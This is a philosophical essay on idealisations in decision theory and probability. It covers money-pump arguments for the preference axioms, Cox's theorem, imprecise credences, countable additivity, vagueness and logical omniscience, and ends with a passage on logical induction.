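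The coffee drinker also remains indifferent after small changes, but only because she cannot taste them. The graduate knows exactly what £500 is worth to her, but has difficulty comparing a life in medicine with a life in music.

Some critics object that completeness requires an opinion about every possible pair of options, which is more than a human mind could hold. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A pocket calculator likewise works out a sum when someone enters the numbers, without storing the sum of every pair. This answers the objection about memory, but not the case of the graduate, who has compared the options and found no ranking.

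Beck and Jahn's objection concerns cases like hers. Some philosophers believe that two options can be incommensurable, or "on a par", which Ruth Chang distinguishes from one being better than the other or the two being exactly equal. If the two careers are incommensurable or on a par, a complete ranking would misrepresent how they compare, and Beck and Jahn find it odd to suppose that anyone has a reason to do that.

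Gustafsson thinks that an exploiter can make the graduate pay for her gap. The obvious attempt fails. If she holds the medical post, someone could offer her the orchestra in exchange, and then offer medicine at £49,500 in exchange for the orchestra. She has no preference against either trade, and if she makes both she has lost £500 a year. But nothing forces her to make the second, and a cautious person would refuse the first. His successful pump exploits that caution. The graduate again starts with medicine at £50,000 and knows that these offers may follow:

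| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine at £49,500 | She receives offer 2 |
| 2 | Medicine at £49,000 | She receives offer 3 |
| 3 | Orchestra at £30,000 | She receives offer 4 |
| 4 | Orchestra at £29,500 | Medicine at £50,000 |

She reasons backwards. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might choose either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks the orchestra at £29,500, which is worse than the orchestra at £30,000, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the orchestra at £30,000. Being cautious, she would accept offer 3. So at offer 2 she would in effect be choosing between medicine at £49,000 and the orchestra at £30,000, and she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks medicine at £49,000 and cannot lead to anything she prefers to medicine at £49,500. So she accepts offer 1 and gives up £500 a year, though she could have kept her post by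 refusing every offer.

The argument needs several premises besides the rule that nobody should pay for what she can keep for free. Gustafsson assumes that if small changes on one side of a gap leave it open, small changes on the other side do too. He also assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, and that whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent actually does later. The most important premise, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that a person's choice should depend only on the options still open to her and not on her earlier plans.

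Suppose the graduate decides at the start to refuse every offer, and resolves to keep to a plan unless she comes to prefer something else. At offer 4 she doesn't prefer the orchestra at £29,500 to her medical post, so she keeps the post. If she can predict this, she has no reason to pay at offer 1. Gustafsson answers that abandoning the plan at offer 4 would not be irrational. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean she will abandon it, and if she habitually keeps to her plans, she may have good evidence that she won't. It is harder for the professor with circular preferences to avoid paying in this way, because at the last offer she would have to act against a preference.

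The money pump therefore shows that gaps in preferences are risky for people who cannot predict how they will settle the choices those gaps leave open. It does not show that the graduate ought to have had a preference between the careers. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that she be able to fill her gaps without giving up any preference she already has. Some theorists represent such a person by a set of complete rankings and attribute to her only the preferences that all the rankings share.

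### Continuity

Continuity implies that someone who would like an extra penny and does not want to die would accept some small enough chance of death for the penny. This sounds absurd, but it follows from expected utility theory. If she regards death as equivalent to losing £2 million, she should accept any risk of death below about 1 in 200 million to gain a penny.

The best case for the axiom is that people accept such risks all the time. Someone who crosses a road to pick up a coin slightly raises her chance of being killed. A person who would not give up any safety for any amount of money could not cross the road even for a million pounds. Since almost everything she does affects her chance of survival a little, money would hardly ever influence her choices.

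Her preferences would be lexicographic. Just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only to break ties, she would compare her chances of survival first and consider money only if they were equal. To see that no expected utility function fits her, let A be surviving with the penny, B surviving without it, and C dying. The expected utility of ApC is

p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C)

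As p approaches 1, this approaches u(A), which is greater than u(B). It must therefore exceed u(B) for some p below 1, which contradicts her refusal to accept any risk.

No real-valued function can represent her ranking of all combinations of survival chance and money. Suppose some function v did. For each survival chance s, v would give (s, penny) a higher number than (s, no penny), leaving an interval between them. Because she prefers any gain in safety to the penny, the interval for a higher survival chance lies entirely above the interval for a lower one. The intervals therefore never overlap, and there is one for each of the uncountably many values of s. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be uncountably many rational numbers, but there are only countably many. A theorist can still represent her ranking by giving each combination a pair of numbers, one for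 survival and one for money, and comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal.

Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who violates continuity might, for example, pay £1 to remove a risk of death, whether the risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion. An exploiter can collect the full pound for removing as small a risk as he likes. But he always gives her something in return, so she does not pay for what she could have had free. Gustafsson also mentions a rule that compares prospects by their chance of the worst outcome and considers better outcomes only to break ties. This rule satisfies the other three axioms and violates continuity, yet no exploiter can lead someone who follows it to a sure loss.

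Gustafsson therefore needs an additional principle, which forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. He concedes that infinite differences in preference, if they are rational, might justify such payments. Someone who believes that death is infinitely worse than losing a penny will not be persuaded by the argument. Whether anything is infinitely worse than a small loss of money is a question about value, and most people's behaviour suggests they would agree with Gustafsson.

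Beck and Jahn object that continuity makes preferences implausibly fine-grained. They think its main attraction is that it gives a differentiable utility function. Their version of the axiom requires an exact probability p at which the agent is indifferent between ApC and B. Gustafsson's version requires only that some lottery is better than B and another worse. Combining his version with the other axioms produces the exact tipping point, because completeness rules out a range of probabilities over which the agent has no definite attitude. Much of the false precision therefore comes from completeness, and the rest of continuity is the assumption that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. A modeller can often justify this assumption by restricting the model to choices that don't involve such outcomes.

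### Independence

The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The columns show the probability of each prize in Gustafsson's version.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. No utilities fit both preferences. Writing u(5) for the utility of $5 million, and so on, the preference for L1 implies

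0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

after we subtract 0.89 × u(1) from both sides. The preference for L4 implies the same inequality with the sign reversed.

The case for independence as a norm is that the last column should not affect either choice, since L1 and L2 pay the same in that column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, the two choices are identical. Someone who prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3 is therefore basing her choice on a prize she would receive with either lottery.

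People who make these choices can reply that they care about features of a whole lottery, not only about its individual columns. L1 guarantees a million dollars and L2 carries a small risk of getting nothing, whereas someone choosing between L3 and L4 will probably get nothing either way. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences. Theorists also have a reason to assume independence because it gives them utilities whose differences they can compare, which Beck and Jahn note is useful whether or not people ought to satisfy the axiom.

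Most people who choose L1 over L2 would probably also choose $1 million for certain over a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson's simplest money pump for independence works on them. Suppose such a person holds L4, which gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million if an event with a probability of 11 per cent occurs. An exploiter announces that, if the event occurs, he will offer her $1 million in exchange for that chance. She knows she would accept, so keeping L4 amounts to having L3, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. She prefers L4 to L3, so she pays the exploiter $100 now to leave her with L4 and make no later offer. She could have had L4 for free by ignoring him. Gustafsson describes a more complicated pump for people who have the Allais preferences but do not prefer the certain $1 million to the 10/11 chance of $5 million.

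She can escape if she resolves now to refuse the million and sticks to that plan. This is harder for her than for the graduate, because when the time comes she will prefer the million. Gustafsson considers several ways of being resolute and rejects them all. He thinks she is irrational at that moment if she follows the plan against her preference. If she instead changes her preference to fit the plan, she concedes that her original preferences needed changing.

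She could instead describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse for her than simply getting nothing, because of the regret. The $0 in L2 and the $0 in L4 are then different outcomes, and her choices are consistent with independence. Gustafsson allows outcomes to include anything she may rationally care about, but argues that it is irrational to care for their own sake about past plans or options that are no longer available. He acknowledges that this restricts what a person may want, which a purely formal decision theory does not do. The argument for independence thus depends on a substantive claim about what is worth caring about, which Buchak's supporters can dispute. Beck and Jahn seem right to leave the status of independence open.

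Gustafsson's arguments also depend on one another.

| Axiom | Other axioms his argument assumes | Disputed premise |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | None | Earlier plans are irrelevant to later choices |
| Transitivity | Completeness | A slight loss always breaks a tie, or undetectable differences count as zero |
| Independence | Completeness, transitivity | Earlier plans and lost options are irrelevant |
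| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity, independence | No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another |

Someone who rejects the argument for completeness therefore has grounds to doubt the other three. These grounds do not extend to two weaker principles, because Gustafsson's arguments for them do not assume completeness. One forbids circular preferences, and the other forbids preferring BpC to ApC when one prefers A to B.

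### Numerical credences and Cox's theorem

The axioms so far take probabilities as given, but the cyclist has to supply her own. These axioms don't settle whether her credences must be exact and obey the laws of probability. One popular argument that they must is Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946.

Cox started with degrees of plausibility. Write (a|c) for the plausibility of a given c. In outline, he assumed that:

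- each degree of plausibility is a real number
- the plausibility of "not a" depends only on the plausibility of a
- the plausibility of "a and b" depends only on (a|c) and (b|a and c), and rises if one of these rises while the other stays the same
- logically equivalent statements are equally plausible

The last two assumptions do most of the work. Let F be the function that gives the plausibility of a conjunction. We can work out the plausibility of "a and b and d" by combining a and b first, or by combining b and d first, and the answers must agree:

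F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is sufficiently smooth and this holds over a continuous range of values, F must be multiplication, possibly after a change of scale. With the assumption about negation, this leads to the two rules that *Cox theorem* gives as the result:

P(a|c) + P(not a|c) = 1

P(a and b|c) = P(a|c) × P(b|a and c)

A change of scale makes no real difference. Someone who reported the square of every probability would appear to violate the first rule, since she would give heads and tails a plausibility of 0.25 each, but taking square roots restores the ordinary probabilities.

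In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, Colyvan (2004) denies that the theorem shows probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty, as some enthusiasts conclude it does. The theorem relies on classical logic, including the law of excluded middle, which holds that either a statement or its negation is true. Colyvan argues that this is a substantial assumption, and someone who rejects it for vague statements can reject Cox's conclusion about them without being incoherent. Dempster-Shafer theory does without the theorem's premise that one number is enough to represent uncertainty about a statement, because it separates the evidence for the statement from the evidence against it.

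The mathematical conditions are also demanding. The derivation needs a continuous range of plausibility values, which a finite set of statements cannot supply by itself because it has only finitely many degrees of plausibility. Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, examined several sets of assumptions sufficient for a theorem like Cox's and concluded that all of them are "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

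Defenders of probability also use *Dutch books*, the counterpart of money pumps for credences. Suppose the cyclist has a credence of 0.05 that a thief will take her bicycle and 0.90 that none will. If she prices bets by her credences, she will sell a bet that pays £100 in case of theft for £5, and one that pays £100 otherwise for £90. She collects £95 and must pay out £100 whatever happens. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that such arguments constrain an agent's credences but not her preferences, so they cannot help to establish the preference axioms.

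The example assumes that she has a single price for each bet, at which she will either buy or sell. If she has no exact credence, she will deny that she has such a price. John Norton argues more generally in *Not Bayes* that both Dutch book arguments and derivations like Cox's are circular, because they build the laws of probability into their assumptions.

### Imprecise probabilities

A theorist who wants to drop the assumption of exact credences can represent a person by a set of probability functions. If the cyclist thinks the chance of a theft is between 4 and 6 per cent, the set contains a function for each value in that range. She will pay up to £4 for a bet that yields £100 in case of theft, will sell it for £6 or more, and will do neither at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her. If she sells a £100 bet on theft and another on no theft, she charges at least £6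 and £96, which covers the £100 she will have to pay.

Within each probability function in the set, the probabilities of theft and no theft still add up to 1. Joyce (2009) observes that weaker versions of the laws of probability apply to people who lack precise credences. We can therefore accept the plausible norm that degrees of belief should fit together without assuming that they are exact.

The familiar case for imprecision is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single probability function fits both preferences, because one requires red to be more probable than black and the other requires the reverse. But both make sense for someone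 who allows the probability of black to be anything from 0 to 2/3 and judges each bet by its lowest expected payment. The bet on red is worth $33.33, while the bet on black could be worth nothing. The bet on black or yellow is worth $66.67, while the bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as $33.33. Gustafsson considers the preferences irrational because they are open to the same kind of money pump as the Allais preferences, but his argument again assumes that earlier plans are irrelevant.

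Imprecise credences also produce gaps in preference. Whether the cyclist should insure depends on which number in her range of 4 to 6 per cent she uses. If she prefers an option only when it is better on every probability in that range, she prefers neither insuring nor going without. She still doesn't prefer insuring when the premium is cut to £44, so her case passes the small-improvement test for a gap.

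Such gaps can lose a person money. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain between 30 and 70 per cent. One bet wins £15 if it rains and loses £10 if it doesn't, and a second does the opposite. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in her range, so she may refuse each when she considers it alone. Yet accepting both would have gained her £5 whatever the weather. If she knows that both bets are coming, she can plan to accept them together. Like the graduate, she has trouble coordinating her choices over time, and that trouble is not evidence that the chance of rain is 52 rather than 48 per cent. The argument for exact credences as a norm is therefore no better than the argument for completeness.

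### Countable additivity

The additivity axiom concerns two events that cannot both happen, but by repeating it we can cover any finite number. *Countable additivity* extends it to infinite lists:

p(E₁ or E₂ or E₃ or …) = p(E₁) + p(E₂) + p(E₃) + …

If credences are countably additive, a lottery with one ticket for every natural number cannot be fair. In a fair lottery, every ticket has the same probability of winning. If that probability were positive, however small, enough tickets together would have a probability above 1, so it must be 0. Countable additivity then makes the probability that some ticket wins 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although some ticket is certain to win.

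The statistician Bruno de Finetti concluded that rationality does not require countable additivity, because a person should be free to regard all the tickets in a countably infinite lottery as equally likely. Savage also left countable additivity out of his axioms. Liu (2020) argues in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism* that Savage's reasons for omitting it were inconclusive.

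One of these reasons was the fair lottery. But Savage regarded it as "flagrantly ad hoc" to assume that the possible states can be divided into any number of equally probable parts. His theory needs only parts that are nearly equal, in the sense that any r of them together are no more probable than any r + 1. Liu also doubts that anyone has to treat all natural numbers alike. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had argued that any real process for picking a number would favour small ones. Liu compares 1729 with a prime number discovered in 2017 that has more than 23 million digits. Before its discovery, hardly anyone could have thought the two equally likely to be picked.

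Savage's other reason was that he wanted every set of states to have a probability, and claimed that no countably additive measure could extend the ordinary notion of length to every set of real numbers. Liu replies that this claim depends on assumptions in set theory. It follows from the usual axioms together with the continuum hypothesis, but Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that such a measure exists under other assumptions.

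Someone who accepts the fair lottery is also vulnerable to a Dutch book. Since her credence in each ticket is 0, she should consider it fair to promise its holder £1 if the ticket wins, and to charge nothing for the promise. If she does this for every ticket, she is certain to lose £1. Liu discusses a related money pump due to Adams. Defenders of finite additivity object that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Liu calls this a double standard, because the same theorists assume that agents can draw infinitely many logical conclusions.

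Liu accepts an idealisation only if the theorist can conceive of what the ideal agent is supposed to do. We understand what it is to draw one more conclusion from a statement, and can imagine someone who never stops. But some sets of points are so irregular that no notion of size applies to them, and we have no idea what considering them in a decision would involve. Liu recommends leaving such sets out. Savage's theory then works with countable additivity as an extra postulate, which says roughly that if each event in a growing series is no more probable than an event B, their union is no more probable than B either. The fair lottery violates this postulate, because the probability that the winning number is at most n is 0 for every n, but the probability that it is some number is 1.

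None of these arguments gives a real person a reason to have countably additive credences. When there are finitely many possible states, countable additivity adds nothing to finite additivity, and the cyclist's table has only two states. A theorist can therefore adopt it to simplify the mathematics without changing any advice to the cyclist, which is how Colyvan thinks an idealisation should be justified.

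## Sharp truth values and logical omniscience

The axioms of probability refer to logical truths and to statements that cannot both be true, so the ideal agent inherits the idealisations of classical logic. She also has to know which statements are logical truths and which cannot both be true, however hard that is to work out.

### Vague words

Classical logic assumes *bivalence*, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. This principle is hard to apply to sentences with vague words such as "tall". A man of 2 metres is tall and a man of 1.5 metres is not, but many speakers would hesitate over a man of 1.8 metres, and measuring him more accurately would not help. Classical logic still counts "he is tall or he is not tall" as a logical truth, an instance of the law of excluded middle, so the ideal agent must give it a credence of 1.

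Gillian Russell (2024), in *How the Laws of Logic Lie*, argues that some laws of logic are false but that logicians may have good reason to keep them. She regards a logician's formal language as simulating a natural language, much as a meteorologist's program simulates a hurricane. In the simulation, a predicate such as "tall" divides all the objects under discussion into those it applies to and those its negation applies to. In a natural language, the rules for using "red" may not settle whether each shade between scarlet and orange counts as red. If so, the clean division is an idealisation, like a perfectly flat surface, and excluded middle holds only because of it.

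Russell shows what happens without this idealisation by using a three-valued logic due to Stephen Kleene. Write 1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one and ½ for an indeterminate one. Then:

v(not A) = 1 − v(A)

v(A or B) = the larger of v(A) and v(B)

If "he is tall" has the value ½, so do "he is not tall", "he is tall or he is not tall", and even "if he is tall, then he is tall". Kleene's logic therefore loses every logical truth of this kind, but it keeps many rules of inference. For example, if "A" and "if A then B" both have the value 1, so does "B". Russell claims that all laws with premises survive, which is slightly too strong. The argument "It is raining, so he is tall or not tall" is valid in classical logic, but in Kleene's logic its premise can be true while its conclusion is indeterminate.

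She finds further idealisations in the same simulation. It always contains at least one object, so "everything is F" entails "something is F". If nothing existed, the first would be trivially true and the second false. The simulation also gives every name exactly one bearer, but "Vulcan", the name astronomers gave to a planet that turned out not to exist, has none.

One could defend the classical laws as claims about the simulation alone, where they have no exceptions. Russell compares this to defending the ideal gas law, pV = nRT. The law is false if it covers all gases. If it covers only ideal gases, it is true, but only because none exist, and it gives us no information about real gases. The same dilemma arises for excluded middle. Everyone agrees that it holds in classical simulations and fails in Kleene's, but to settle which simulation is right, we have to look at the language being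 simulated.

Other philosophers think classical logic describes entailment literally, even for vague language. Roussos cites Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism as a true description of vagueness and does not claim a modeller's freedom to ignore awkward results. Suppose English usage permits any cut-off for "tall" between 1.75 and 1.85 metres. A man of 1.8 metres falls on one side of the line wherever we draw it, so "he is tall or he is not tall" is true on every permitted cut-off. Supervaluationists count such a sentence as simply true. "He is tall" is true on only some cut-offs, so they count it as neither true nor false. The theory therefore keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence. It also makes it true that tallness begins at an exact height, since it does on every permitted cut-off, although no claim that it begins at a particular height is true. Timothy Williamson keeps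 both principles by holding that "tall" has a single real boundary whose position we cannot know.

Russell's claim that excluded middle is false therefore depends on an unsettled question about vagueness. Russell acknowledges this, since whether an assumption is an idealisation depends on what its target is like. Someone who only wants advice can often avoid the question. The cyclist's table has one column for theft and one for no theft, and it is unclear which column applies if a thief takes only the wheels. Suppose the cyclist gives that case a credence of 0.01 and would lose £150 in it. Going without insurance then has an expected utility of −51.5, while insuring has an expected utility of −45 if the insurer counts the loss as theft and −46.5 if not. The cyclist should insure either way, so treating "theft" as sharp does no harm here.

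### How the axioms imply omniscience

The demand for certainty in logical truths is part of a more general one, *logical omniscience*. An agent is logically omniscient if she fully believes every logical truth and her credences respect every entailment. Suppose that A entails B. The axioms then give, in three steps:

1. p(B) + p(not B) = 1, because "B or not B" is a logical truth and its two halves exclude each other.
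2. p(A) + p(not B) ≤ 1, because A and "not B" cannot both be true, and no probability exceeds 1.
3. Therefore p(A) ≤ p(B).

If A entails B, an agent who is certain of A must also be certain of B. If A and B entail each other, she must give them the same credence. The first step of the derivation uses excluded middle, so someone who rejects that law for vague sentences can resist the derivation for those sentences. This objection doesn't apply to mathematics, where the sentences are precise and the entailments can be very hard to find.

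Fermat's Last Theorem is the usual example. Fermat claimed in 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but Andrew Wiles completed a proof only in 1994. Since the theorem follows from the usual axioms of mathematics, a mathematician in 1950 who was certain of those axioms should, according to the model, have been certain of the theorem too. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) describes as absurd the same result for knowledge, that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) would know all its theorems.

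The digits of π provide a more ordinary case. Most people would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities for the billionth decimal digit a credence of 0.1. These credences add up to 1 and seem unobjectionable. But the definition of π and the axioms of arithmetic entail which digit it is, so the ideal agent gives that digit a credence of 1 and the other nine 0. If the digit is 7, she would pay up to £100 for a bet that yields £100 if it is 7, and if it isn't, she would pay nothing. An ordinary person might pay £10 in either case. Leonard Savage raised this difficulty about his own theory in 1967, noting that someone who had to bet on a remote digit would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

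### How hard the checking would be

In his article "Minimal Rationality" (1981), Cherniak pointed out that nobody can infer everything that follows from even one belief, because p entails "p and p", "p and p and p", and so on without end. His objection applies to any finite creature, even one with the resources of a whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe.

One might hope that people could at least check their beliefs for consistency. A truth table does this by listing every combination of truth values for the basic statements and looking for one that makes all the beliefs true. Each additional independent statement doubles the number of lines. In the 1986 book Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. He concluded that 138 logically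 independent propositions would defeat it. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce:

- lines in the table: 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹
- time per line: about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds
- time available: about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds
- lines checked: about 1.1 × 10⁴¹, or less than a third of the table

Truth tables are a crude method, however. Computer programs regularly solve consistency problems with many thousands of basic statements, because they can rule out huge blocks of lines at once. Cherniak's figure is therefore not a limit on what machines can check. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, provides better evidence for his conclusion. Every known method takes exponentially long on some consistency problems. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve them all in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Many consider P ≠ NP the most fundamental conjecture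 in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide every case in logic with "every" and "some".

Artemov and Kuznets (2012), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, define logical omniscience in terms of computational complexity. An agent is not omniscient if, whenever the logic counts her as knowing F, someone can find a proof of F in time polynomial in the length of the statement that she knows F. In standard logics of knowledge, that statement can be short even when every proof of F is very long. Artemov and Kuznets instead consider logics whose statements have the form "t is her justification for F". If F is hard to prove, t is long too, so the length of the statement reflects the work needed to know F.

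### Omniscience as a standard

Some philosophers accept omniscience as a genuine ideal. David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), defends probabilistic coherence as an ideal that no human can fully attain. Declan Smithies, in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* (2015), goes further and argues that everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, because the logical facts themselves provide it. A person may have this justification but be unable to use it.

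Roussos objects that it is plainly wrong to call mathematicians irrational for not knowing whether Fermat's theorem was true. He thinks rationality concerns how beliefs fit together and change, and does not require abilities vastly different from our own. Defenders of the ideal can answer that falling short of it is not a reason to blame someone. As Carr's defence of ideal epistemology showed, a standard can still apply even if nobody meets it.

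The π example raises a harder problem for them. Suppose the billionth digit is 7, and someone with no mathematical training is certain of it because 7 is her lucky number. Her credences about the digit match the ideal agent's exactly. A careful person who gives each digit a credence of 0.1 doesn't match the ideal agent, yet is clearly more rational. Smithies can say that the lucky guesser has justification for her belief but does not base the belief on it. This is a good answer, but it relies on a requirement about how people form their beliefs, which the probability axioms do not contain. So even if omniscience describes perfect rationality, agreement with the ideal agent's credences is a poor measure of how rational a real person is.

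### Omniscience as an artefact

Roussos treats logical omniscience as a side effect of a useful way of representing beliefs. He finds it plausible that if a person knows that A entails B, her credence in B should not be lower than her credence in A. But the standard model does not represent what she knows about logic. Modellers often identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's theorem are both true in every possible situation, so the model represents them by the same set and cannot give them different credences. Roussos's modeller assumes for simplicity that the agent knows all entailments. Together with the norm about known entailments, this assumption produces omniscience.

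Sturgeon (2023), in *When Epistemic Models Misfire*, considers a similar choice of diagnosis for cases where natural assumptions about rationality combine to give faulty advice about extreme credences. Either one of the assumptions is wrong or the model has formalised it badly. If Roussos is right, logical omniscience is a case of bad formalisation, because the model turns a norm about known entailments into one about all entailments.

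Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, takes a similar view of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. She argues that complaining that its agents know every tautology is like complaining that physicists use frictionless planes, since both idealisations are suitable for studying some phenomena but not others. Roussos acknowledges a similar limit on his own modeller's agent, who can't be used to study how people learn by deduction because she already knows every entailment.

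Omniscience is hard to dismiss, though, while keeping the usual arguments for the rest of the model. Suppose that a mathematician in 1990 had a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's theorem and priced bets accordingly. She would sell a bet for £90 that paid £100 if the theorem was true, and would lose £10 whatever happened. This is the same kind of Dutch book as the one against the cyclist whose credences in theft and no theft added up to 0.95. If sure losses show that credences must add up, they also seem to show that she should have been certain of the theorem. Anyone who calls the demand for certainty an artefact has to explain why the demand that credences add up is not. A natural explanation is that a bookmaker in 1990 had no proof either, and so could not have known that he was certain to win.

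In practice, it can also be unclear who decides what counts as an artefact. Kasbergen (2017), in *Abstractions and Idealisations in Epistemic Logic*, found that epistemic logicians seldom write down the aims of their models, so she interviewed ten of them. Their views differed so much that she divided the field into four research agendas: formal, philosophical, societal and computer science. She concluded that omniscience might be acceptable under one agenda but not under another. A reader who does not know a model's purpose therefore cannot tell which of its results to disregard.

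### Omniscience as a distortion of the subject

Cherniak's criticism is more radical. We predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, and this works only if they draw some of the conclusions that matter to them. Suppose a woman lives below a dam and believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If she never drew the useful conclusion that the dam would break, we would doubt that she had these beliefs at all. But if having beliefs required drawing every useful conclusion, no human being would have beliefs. Cherniak therefore proposes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful from her own point of view. Much of her intelligence lies in choosing which inferences to make. If the woman spent the afternoon deducing "p and p and p" from p, she would make no logical mistakes, but she would miss the inference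 she needs to escape the flood.

Hooker's distinction between reversible and degenerate idealisations explains why this matters. A reversible idealisation simplifies only in quantity. For example, a block slides down a nearly frictionless plane almost exactly as it would down a perfectly frictionless one, so a physicist can put a little friction back and correct the answer. A degenerate idealisation removes structure that the theory needs. In a well-known example from fluid mechanics, a ball moving steadily through an idealised fluid with no viscosity meets no drag. In real water it meets considerable drag, which does not shrink steadily to nothing as the viscosity is reduced. To explain the drag, a physicist has to study the thin layer of water next to the ball's surface, which the idealised theory leaves out.

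Hooker thinks Cherniak is best read as accusing traditional theories of rationality of degenerate idealisation. Although computing power is a quantity, we cannot model a limited person by starting with unlimited power and reducing it a little. A person with any limit, however high, must choose which inferences to make, organise her memory and decide when to stop, while an agent with no limit does none of these things. If a theory of rationality should explain how to do them well, idealising to an omniscient agent removes what it needs to explain. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, later described such theories as assuming "that people have God's brain".

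What counts as essential structure depends on the question, which weakens this argument. Engineers still use the theory of fluids without viscosity to calculate the flow some distance from a wing. Similarly, the cyclist needs only two multiplications to compare her options, and an omniscient agent with her credences and utilities would reach the same answer. Hooker's charge is convincing for theories of reasoning, which are about how to choose inferences, but much less convincing for a theory of how evidence bears on a hypothesis when all the relevant deductions are easy.

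### Hacking and Garber

Ian Hacking proposed a repair in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, where a statement is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false. The axioms then require her to be certain only of what she knows, and to add her credences in two statements only if she knows that the statements exclude each other. The mathematician of 1990 may therefore keep her credence of 0.9 in Fermat's theorem. The Dutch book against her also fails if the bookmaker is required to know no more than she does. Hacking also allows that someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without yet knowing B.

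The axioms now constrain a person only as far as her logical knowledge goes. Someone who failed to notice that a theft and no theft exclude each other could have a credence of 0.9 in each and break no rule. Cherniak's requirement that she draw some useful inferences would help, but it does not specify which. *The Universality of Logic* argues against Cherniak that all rational creatures share certain logical abilities, and that we can know this a priori. If so, no correct theory of what is feasible for rational creatures can count those abilities as too difficult for them, and the abilities could supply a minimum for Hacking's theory.

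Daniel Garber approached the subject from the history of science. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explained the excess, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But if E is the evidence about Mercury and everyone is already certain of it, conditionalising on E leaves their credence in any hypothesis H unchanged, because p(E) = 1 and p(H and E) = p(H). The evidence apparently cannot support the theory. Garber suggested that what Einstein learned in 1915 was a logical fact, that H entails E. An omniscient agent would have known this already, so Garber had to give up part of omniscience. He added new basic statements of the form "H entails E" to the language and let the agent be uncertain of them. The only rule specific to these statements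 corresponds to modus ponens:

p(H and "H entails E") = p(H and E and "H entails E")

Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in relativity, 0.3 that relativity entails the shift, and 0.15 in both. When she learns of the entailment, she raises her credence in relativity to 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5.

Garber proved that such credences are consistent with the probability axioms, so discovering the entailment can support the theory. His result does not show that it must, since with a joint credence of 0.06 the discovery would have made no difference. His physicist is still omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so she can complete Cherniak's truth table instantly. Garber's idealisation is therefore weaker than the standard one but still far beyond human powers. As Roussos notes, models that drop the standard assumption tend to be complex, which is one reason philosophers who reject omniscience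 as a norm continue to use models that contain it.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a more direct reason to drop logical omniscience, because they want to build agents that reason. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) observe that what a machine knows depends on the reasoning we expect of it as well as on what it has been told. It may be physically impossible for the machine to see every logical consequence of that information.

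### Logical induction

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) summarises a theory from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that attempts to do without logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (2016) sets out the theory at length. The theory describes a reasoner who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. It treats her probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.5 means she will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

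Traders try to make money from the reasoner. Each follows a rule that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that the proofs so far leave open. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits her.

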